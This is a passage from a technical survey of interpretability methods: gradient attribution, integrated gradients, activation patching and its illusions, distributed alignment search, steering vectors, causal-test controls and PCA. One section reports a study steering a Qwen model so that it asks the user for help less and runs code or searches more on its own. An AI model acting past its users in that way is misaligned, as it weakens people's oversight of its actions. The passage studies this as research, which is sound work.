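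A common remedy is to take the root mean square of the scores, which is 1 in this example. This stops scores of opposite sign from cancelling, but it discards the sign of the effect. It also doesn't remove ties. The squared slopes along any set of n perpendicular axes still add up to ‖g‖², so their total can't distinguish one such set from another.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduce the saturation problem by averaging the gradient along a path. The usual path is a straight line from a baseline state b to the current state h. If ḡ is the average gradient on that line, the attribution of a direction v is

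(v·(h − b))(ḡ·v)

In the saturated example, with a baseline of zero, h1 gets an attribution of 0.49995, which is exactly how much the probability falls when h1 is set to zero.

These attributions add up to f(h) − f(b) over a complete set of perpendicular directions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. Completeness makes the total meaningful, but the total is again the same in every basis. Integrated gradients correct the size of a score, but they don't identify a unique direction, because the average ḡ is also a single vector and directions at the same angle to it still have the same average slope.

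Integrated gradients can also give different results from ablation. In the state (10, 10, 0), either of the first two entries is enough to make a left turn almost certain. Integrated gradients attribute 0.25 to each of these entries, but ablating one changes the probability by only 0.00005. This is because integrated gradients give each entry a share of the total change from the baseline, while ablation measures the effect of removing one entry when the other stays.

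The attributions also depend on the baseline. For the toy agent's next output in the state (2, 1, 0), a baseline of zero gives the three axes attributions of 2, 1 and 0. If the average state is (1, 1, 0), using it as the baseline gives 1, 0 and 0. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

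Some researchers try to settle the choice of attribution method with axioms. According to *Interpretability*, a post in defence of integrated gradients, the most widely accepted axioms still allow a class of methods that use different paths. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that attributions stay consistent when the coordinates change, which singles out the straight path. This requirement determines how to score directions, but the researcher still has to choose which directions to score.

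### More outputs and later steps

Extra outputs help more, because each one can contribute a new gradient. The toy agent's current output has the gradient (1, 1, 0), which separates h3 from the other two axes. It also separates the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) from all three axes, because the slope along that direction is 4/3. The h1 and h2 axes have equal slopes on this output and every later one, because their difference lies in the null space.

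### Choosing directions with gradients

Gradients can also help choose the directions. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used them this way for an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. The agent has no memory and acts on a single image. One of its outputs, the value function, estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

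They used integrated gradients to divide this value among the activations of a hidden layer. Because some attributions were negative, they separated the positive and negative parts before applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers using a small number of non-negative patterns. When they kept only a few directions, factorising attributions usually gave more salient features than factorising activations. Their explanation is that attribution reflects both what a neuron responds to and whether that response matters to the output.

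The method's total attribution doesn't depend on the basis, but its factorisation does, because rotating a vector with only positive entries can make some of them negative. Most of the resulting directions lay close to a single channel of the network.

Hilton and colleagues tested a direction that seemed to detect buzzsaws by editing the next layer's weights so that it ignored that direction. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.20%. The edit had about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible, and repeating the procedure never raised this above about 50%. They infer that the agent has other ways to detect buzzsaws.

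Their attributions also sometimes had an unexpected sign. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, the network could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls, and behave much the same either way. Attribution would correctly describe whichever version the network had learned, but someone who expected walls to raise the estimate would misread the second.

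### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more general method that combines activations and gradients. For each layer, it runs PCA on the activations, drops directions with almost no variance, and rescales the others so that they are uncorrelated with equal variance. It then computes the Jacobian from this layer to the next for every data point and stacks these matrices into one. The right singular vectors of the stacked matrix become the new axes. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how sensitive the next layer is to them over the whole dataset. The method drops those with almost no effect and scales the others by their importance. It works backwards from the last layer, so a direction's importance depends on its effect on features already found relevant in later layers.

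*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) provides the theory behind the Local Interaction Basis. According to the paper, linear dependence among activations, or among gradients, lets a network's parameters vary without changing what the network computes. PCA uses only the activations, so it ranks a direction highly if it varies a great deal, even when it has no effect on later computation. The Local Interaction Basis removes such directions.

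In a simplified version for the toy agent, the entries of the recorded states are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the PCA stage changes nothing. The features to predict are the current and next outputs, whose gradients are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Stacking these gradients gives one direction with no effect, (1, −1, 0)/√2, which the method correctly drops. The other two directions are approximately (0.66, 0.66, 0.37) and (−0.26, −0.26, 0.93). Both mix the stored value h3 with the entries that drive the current turn. The method finds the relevant two-dimensional space, but its axes inside that space don't match the steps of the update rule.

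Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with PCA on several networks, starting with a small transformer that they trained from five random seeds to add two numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 irrelevant directions in the PCA bases and 3 in the new ones, over all five seeds. But the new directions were not clearly easier to interpret. Networks trained on this task typically represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. The 30 leading new directions included fewer that mostly followed a single frequency than PCA's top 30 for one seed, the same number for three and more for one.

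The clearest gains came from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many connections between directions in neighbouring layers a network needs to keep almost all its accuracy. The new basis needed fewer than PCA for every layer and seed. It also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. In the last layer, that direction alone separated the two groups almost as well as the network's full output. (The areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, were 0.932 and 0.946.)

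Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice between animals and vehicles. But the edit supplies part of the correct answer, and the same edit to any other direction with enough influence on that choice could also raise accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that this direction is unique.

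The method brought little benefit in language models. In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had a slight, noisy advantage. The first four directions mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and the others they examined were not particularly interpretable. PCA gave very similar results. The new basis was consistently sparser in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but the researchers judged that even this improvement would not make GPT2-small understandable. Their subjective impression was that sparse autoencoder features were easier to interpret.

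One possible reason is that the method can't find more directions than the state has dimensions, so it would miss some features if the model has more than that. Another, suggested in a reader's comment on *The Local Interaction Basis*, is that saturated softmaxes may block gradients the method needs. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Activation statistics don't determine the effect of an edit

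Researchers often choose a dictionary's latents by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, published in October, examined whether the first kind of evidence supports the second kind of use. Their target is the average first-order effect of a specified edit:

α = average of Δ(h)·∇f(h)

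Here Δ(h) is the change that the edit makes to the state h, which is constant for steering but not for ablation.

Their first result is that activations and outputs alone generally don't determine α. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between recorded states, and let w be a vector perpendicular to all of V. Choose one recorded state h₀ and define a second function:

f′(h) = f(h) + w·(h − h₀)

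The added term is zero for every recorded state, so f and f′ agree on all the data, and every correlation, statistical test and probe gives the same result for both. But the gradient of f′ is the gradient of f plus w, so the effect of an edit differs by w times the average edit. If the average edit has any component outside V, we can choose w to make the effect any real number.

In the toy agent, suppose that h3 is zero in every recorded state. The function h1 + h2 + c × h3 then fits the next output perfectly for every value of c, so the recorded data can't determine c. Adding 1 to h3 changes that output by c, which can be found by computing the agent's gradient with respect to h3. In this agent, it is 1.

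The proposition assumes that f′ is a possible alternative to f, but a particular network architecture may not be able to produce it. The argument also weakens as recorded states fill more of the space. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each evaluation group had at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, and typically almost all of a steering edit lay outside it. A larger sample could span many more dimensions. PCA directions with nonzero variance always lie inside V, so the proposition doesn't apply to edits along them. Even so, many curved functions pass through the same recorded points with different slopes.

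### Three reasons why a probe misjudges an edit

To compare correlation with intervention in the same units, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicts the output from one latent's direction at the last token. The probe's slope implies a change ρ for any given edit. They prove that

ρ − α = S + C − E

where each term has a separate cause.

S, the Stein residual, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the average local slope. In the saturated agent, suppose half the states have y = −10 and half have y = 10. A line through these points has a slope of 0.05, but the local slope is 0.000045 at both points. S is zero if the output is a linear function of the state plus a constant, or if the states follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction.

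The omitted-variable term, C, arises when the edit differs from the pattern that accompanies the probe's reading in the data. In Guo and colleagues' example, two entries always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry has a slope of 1, yet editing that entry has no effect. This also follows from the difference between reading and writing directions.

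E accounts for edits whose size varies with the output's sensitivity. Suppose a latent's activation and the output's slope along its direction are both 1 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others. Ablation changes the output by −0.1 on average, but multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives −0.01. E is the difference, −0.09. E is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt.

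### Results from four language models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four language models, using one published dictionary for each. They chose eleven tasks covering factual recall, word puzzles, patterns within a prompt and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer. Their main selection method, FDFI, scores a latent's importance while allowing for dependence among latents.

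| Model | Selected latent–task pairs | Median size of attribution relative to probe slope | Correct sign for ablation: gradient | Correct sign for ablation: probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

When Guo and colleagues selected latents by the size of their probe slopes and steered them by a small amount, the real response was typically 130 to 400 times smaller than the slope implied. Attribution matched the response almost exactly, but this is mainly a check on the calculation, because the response to a small enough edit has to match what the gradient predicts.

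Ablation is a more demanding test because the edit is finite. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scores below 50% partly because it uses only the last token. It therefore predicts zero for a latent that is active only at earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a negligible probe prediction but a non-negligible attribution. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of these misses but still overstated the effects.

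For larger steering edits, Guo and colleagues scaled the step to each latent's highest observed activation. At that scale, the attribution had the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that scale, the real response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for most pairs. A first-order estimate that is good at a normal activation level may therefore be inaccurate at the strengths some steering experiments use.

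The difference affects which latents a researcher would select. Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating FDFI's top-ranked latent barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results. In 28 comparisons across the four models, attribution identified the latent with the largest steering response 16 times, FDFI 3 times and the probe slope once. On new prompts, sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope in every combination of model and task. On average, they also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in every model except Gemma-2-2B.

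In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most dictionary latents were informative about only one of these concepts, but steering the latent that correlated best with a concept often changed several other concepts. Most concepts were also spread over several latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

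### Accurate estimates for more than one direction

These experiments are strong evidence that gradients contain information about edits that is missing from activation statistics, but they are not evidence that the selected latents are the model's own units of computation. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it.

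Accurate gradient estimates aren't enough to separate tied directions, because the estimates can be accurate for all of them. In the toy agent, the gradient exactly predicts how adding any of the three axes, or (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), changes the next output.

Selecting the latent with the largest effect doesn't solve this either, because the result depends on which directions the dictionary contains. For a small edit of fixed length, none of them can have a larger first-order effect than the gradient direction, so a researcher who wanted only the largest effect could use the gradient without a dictionary.

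## What ablation, patching and steering can and cannot separate

Ablation, patching and steering change the network's state by a finite amount and let the network continue running, so they can detect effects that a gradient misses, such as those hidden by saturation. If the behaviour shifts as predicted, the test shows that this change to the state affects the behaviour on these inputs, but not that the network normally produces the behaviour by varying its state along the same direction.

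Suppose h3 is zero in every state the toy agent reaches. Adding 5 to h3 raises the next output by 5, so steering along h3 works even though h3 has never influenced any of the agent's turns. Ablating h3 correctly shows no effect, because h3 is already zero.

Ablating a direction can change the output even if that direction carries no information about what the agent has observed. For example, if h1 is 5 in every state, setting it to zero lowers the output by 5. Setting h1 to its average value avoids this. Ablation can also miss a direction that the network uses when another part of the state is enough to produce the same behaviour, as in the saturated state (10, 10, 0).

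Patching the whole state seems safer because it inserts only values that the network has produced together on a real input. But patching along one direction leaves the rest of the state as it was, so it may create a combination that the network never produces.

### A patch that combines two unrelated directions

Patching along v from a source state s into a state h changes an output with gradient g by about

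(v·(s − h)) × (g·v)

Patching along v changes the output only if the two runs differ along v and the output is sensitive to v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the difference and the sensitivity can come from different parts of v.

Patching along the sum of two perpendicular directions can change the output even when patching along either one alone has no effect. This can happen when one direction is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but changing it doesn't affect the output, and the other is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies between inputs but would affect the output if it did. Patching along the sum picks up the variation in the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.

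Their example is a small linear network that turns a number x into three numbers and then back into x:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h2 + h3

In normal runs h3 carries the signal. The output ignores h1, which varies with x, and h2 is always zero. Take a run with x = 1, where the state is (1, 0, 1), and patch into it from a run with x = 5, where the state is (5, 0, 5). Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h3 alone:

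1. The source state has a component of 5/√2 along v, and the original state has 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives a change of (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what it would be if v held the value of x, and the same is true for every other pair of inputs. But h2 is now 2, which never happens in a normal run, and h3 still holds the old value.

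### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found real cases in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name.

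The layer 8 MLP (multilayer perceptron) sits between these two groups of heads. It processes each token position separately and seemed to contribute little to the task. Its 3,072 internal activations reach the rest of the network only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so the matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues searched both places with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch produces a chosen output. Here the patch had to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They measured how far it reduced the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, and how often it changed the model's answer:

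| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its null-space component, which has no effect on its own. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the existence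 of such a direction isn't evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task.

They found the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Patching along a learned MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a known method that edits facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This would explain why that method can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

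Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to this problem. At a given layer and position, everything that earlier layers have computed for that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. The direction that DAS found there had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the attention scores that select the name, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend searching for directions in such bottlenecks and checking what a direction does inside the model as well as its effect on the final output.

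A recurrent agent's full hidden state is also a bottleneck, since everything the agent remembers passes through it, but it can still have a null space. In the toy agent, the states (1, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) both give an output of 2 now and at every later step. Patching the second state into the first along the direction (1/2, −1/2, 1/√2) gives approximately (2, 0, 1.41), which raises the next output to 3.41. Patching the whole state would leave every output at 2.

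### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label "interpretability illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue, among other things, that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider correct in the three-number example also fails the null-space test. That direction, h3 or (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder, from x = 5 into x = 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

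This result depends on the remainder being shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as is usual in patching, makes the output exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap, but here it closes it. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, however, because the remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also points along (0, 2, 1) and so also gives 5. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the result for the supposedly correct direction. The test can't separate the two directions in this example because a single output leaves only one direction outside the null space. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

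Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are somewhat artificial in the small example, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Their argument therefore assumes that the model's components are meaningful units, and they defend this assumption with evidence that attention heads and MLPs serve different functions.

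Wu and colleagues also question the measurements. They interpret a 4% rate of changed answers as a failed search, since DAS has reached about 85% in their own work on another task. The logit difference can exaggerate small effects. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so one that reliably shifts half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

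The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some edit that produces the other answer. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on different ones.

When they repeated the name experiment, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups therefore largely agree about where GPT-2 handles name order, but they disagree about what to call a direction that can influence the output from somewhere else. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Even on that reading, it would be evidence of what the network can do after an edit, not of how it normally does the task.

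### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state. To first order, the effects of patching along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to g·(s − h), the effect of patching the whole state. (The algebra is the same as for attributions.) So one direction can exceed the whole only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

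In their two-dimensional example, the state changes by (1, 0) between the runs and the gradient is (1, 1). Patching either the whole state or only the direction (1, 0) changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the change and the gradient changes the output by 1.21, and patching perpendicular to that halfway direction changes it by −0.21. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction changes the output by 0.5. This second case repeats Makelov and colleagues' construction, with a disconnected direction along the change and a dormant one along the gradient.

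If all pairs of inputs share the same gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, the largest possible effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of patching the whole state. In the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction has 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

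Whether a search finds such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a more confident answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error whose target is the effect of replacing the entire input. Patching the whole last state has exactly that effect, so it serves as the reference. They tested 1,168 combinations of task and model, across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the reference in 1,103 of them, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. When training started from the same initial directions but used the squared error, the effect was a median of 3% away from the reference.

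They also tested 18,221 locations inside six of the smaller models. At 16,489 of them, the direction learned with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 locations, the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

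Patching some learned directions had a much larger effect than patching the whole state at locations where the whole state had a modest effect. In a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching the learned direction had 86%. Almost nine-tenths of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers froze the attention weights, so the edit worked mainly by changing what later positions attended to.

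Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the direction wasn't trained. Summed over locations and excluding the name task, patching along the average change in the state had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state. Patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect, and patching along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times. A training objective that rewards large effects tends to select directions like the halfway one.

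Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction. The researcher patches the whole state at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the layer, and uses the effect as a reference. The researcher then reports the direction's effect as a multiple of this reference, with confidence intervals. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute any excess above 1 to the objective. If the reference isn't above zero, the direction's effect isn't evidence that the network uses the location. They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention frozen. The check needs at most five edited runs per test pair.

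The check measures the size of an effect but doesn't show whether the direction is the right one, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge. In the three-number example, (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes because it has the same effect as the whole state. An effect larger than the whole state's can also come from real contributions that oppose each other. If a cue raises the toy agent's h1 by 3 and lowers h2 by 2, patching h1 alone has three times the effect of patching the whole state, because h1 really does contribute 3 and h2 cancels 2 of it.

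Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for one such source of cancellation. In some grammar tasks, the two sentences had different subject nouns, one singular and the other plural. Using the same noun in both sentences left the excess almost unchanged, which rules out that explanation but not every kind of opposing contribution.

### Searches that can fit almost anything

DAS can only use straight directions in the state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without this restriction. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as which name came first, and transforms the state with an invertible function φ, which in DAS is essentially a rotation. Some of the transformed numbers stand for the variable. The researcher swaps them between two runs, reverses the transformation and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm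 passes if the outputs match its predictions.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can pass this test on any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs give different states and that, at every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it. Under these conditions, φ can work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the state and then moves the state to one that gives the required answer.

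Such functions can also be learned in practice. Using a flexible neural network as φ, Sutter and colleagues got 100% accuracy on the name task from language models with random weights, which can't do the task. When they restricted φ to rotations, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. This supports the restriction somewhat, although rotations sometimes scored higher than the model.

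The flexible φ worked on new sentences but failed when none of a sentence's names had appeared in its training data. A held-out test is therefore useful only if it changes whatever a lookup table could rely on. The dilemma in the title is that a rotation may miss information stored non-linearly, while a flexible φ succeeds too easily. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a complexity in between.

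Restricting the search doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms on subsets of its neurons. Both algorithms got perfect scores on the swapping test, each in several different places in the network.

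### Five traits and one behavioural axis

Different directions can also have similar effects on an agent's behaviour. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, looked for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a language model in which three out of every four layers are recurrent. For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that called for more or less of it, trained a linear probe on a sparse autoencoder's latent activations, and used the autoencoder's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a steering vector.

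The test had 50 tasks in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Yap ran each task once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in all. Yap used simple counts as proxies for the traits. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help and as deferential if it did. Tool use was the number of other tool calls, persistence was the number of turns, and risk was the share of calls that ran code or wrote files. The table gives the effects at strength 2 as Cohen's d. It leaves out deference, whose values are those for autonomy with the sign reversed.

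| Steering vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, and none had its largest effect on its own trait alone. Yap concludes that they mainly shift behavior along one shared axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. Yet the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines no higher than 0.086. Most of these cosines compare vectors from different layers, which makes them hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors act at the same layer and have a cosine of −0.065.

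The evidence for a shared axis is weaker for persistence and risk calibration. These two vectors had the largest effects on autonomy but only small effects on tool use, and Yap describes them elsewhere as suppressing behaviour without redirecting it. A run with no tool calls counts as autonomous because the model didn't ask the user. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors did make the model act more, although the deference vector was meant to make it more deferential and did the opposite.

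Yap reports no random-direction control, so the shared effect might be a general response to large disturbances. At strength 3, the tool-use edit was 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream. Testing random vectors of the same size would show whether the model stops asking for help whenever an edit disturbs it this much.

The autonomy and tool-use vectors looked alike on the broader counts but produced different kinds of tool calls. Without steering, 78% of calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, 48% ran code and 44% searched the web. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, 5% ran code and 88% searched the web.

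An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee a useful steering direction. The probes for the tool-use and risk vectors were almost equally accurate, with R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.792 and 0.795. Steering with the tool-use vector increased the number of tool calls, but steering with the risk vector produced no increase at best.

In another test, the autonomy vector had an effect when Yap added it only while the model was processing the prompt, but no significant effect when added only while the model was generating text. Yap infers that the model commits to a course of action while processing the prompt and carries the decision forward in its recurrent state. However, the model's attention layers also retain information from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish which kind of memory holds the decision.

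### Controls for a causal test

Each of the following controls excludes a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it rules out | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions of the same length | Any disturbance of this size would have the effect | Any direction partly aligned with the gradient |
| Patching the whole state | The effect is larger than the one the network passes on at this location | A wrong direction whose effect has the right size |
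| Held-out inputs | The direction fits only the examples used to find it | An unused route that works on all inputs |
| Side effects | The edit changes behaviour in general | Several directions with the same specific effect |
| Dose curve | The effect appears only at one strength or with one sign | Directions with matching curves |

Steering along a random direction can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The chosen direction still had a much larger effect: at the lower strength, it raised the outcome by 23.7 points relative to the random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random edits made some larger Qwen models drift from Chinese towards English. A single random direction is therefore a poor control, and it is better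 to compare a steering effect with the spread of effects from many random directions.

The random-direction control is easy to pass, even with many directions, because random directions in a large state barely align with the gradient. In a state with 2,048 entries, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient would have about 4.5 times the first-order effect of a typical random one.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors made from differences between averages with three kinds of control at 109 settings. The steering vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out data, while the controls stayed near zero. The first control used random vectors of the same length. The second repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which rules out an effect of the examples or the method alone. The third matched how much the edit disrupted outputs on unrelated prompts,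 since vectors of equal length can cause very different amounts of disruption. According to the study, passing these controls doesn't make a direction the unique representation of the behaviour.

The editing procedure itself can also change the output by accident. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) checked for this with four edits that should do nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself. For each real patch, it included 32 random patches and one that transferred a different operation. The patch from a different operation is a better test of whether the content matters, because random vectors may not resemble anything the network produces.

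Held-out inputs should differ from the original ones in ways that matter to the claim. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, using several answer formats. The standardised effect was 4.94 with the original format and about 5 with two others, but zero with the original coding reversed. Testing new questions in the original format would not have revealed this dependence. Even a broad held-out test can't rule out that a direction works through a route the model doesn't normally use, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 shows.

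Researchers can find side effects only by measuring behaviours that the edit isn't supposed to change. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) applied a vector for analogy use to creative-writing prompts that didn't call for analogies. The text stayed fluent, which counts against general damage, but it became longer and contained more analogies. Such side effects count against a claim that the direction controls only one behaviour. The direction may still correspond to a real internal variable, since one variable may influence several behaviours.

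A dose curve shows how the effect changes with the strength and sign of the edit. Adding the analogy vector raised an analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41 on prompts that normally produce analogies. Yap tested only positive strengths. The autonomy vector increased tool calls at strengths up to 3, but at 5 the model made no calls at all. The tool-use vector had a less regular effect. The share of runs without any tool call was 38% before steering, 58% at strength 2 and 26% at strength 3. A result at a single strength would have been misleading about either vector. But matching curves can't establish that two directions are the same, as h1 and h2 in the toy agent show.

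## What PCA and learned dictionaries each determine

PCA and sparse autoencoders, the usual sources of candidate directions for causal tests, each find directions by solving an optimisation problem. If the problem has several solutions, the directions depend partly on arbitrary details of the calculation. A unique solution gives everyone who applies the method to the same states the same directions, but these may still have little to do with how the network uses its state.

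### When principal components are unique

PCA uses only the covariance matrix of the recorded states. If the variances along the components all differ, the components are unique apart from their signs. If two variances are equal, any two perpendicular axes in the plane of those components work equally well, so PCA determines the plane but not the axes.

Suppose a state with two numbers holds two features in the directions a = (0.87, 0.5) and b = (0.87, −0.5), which are 60 degrees apart:

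h = z₁a + z₂b

The activations z₁ and z₂ are independent, and each has variance 1. The first entry of h then has variance 1.5, the second has variance 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. So PCA returns a unique pair of components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which point along the sum and the difference of the two features rather than along either feature.

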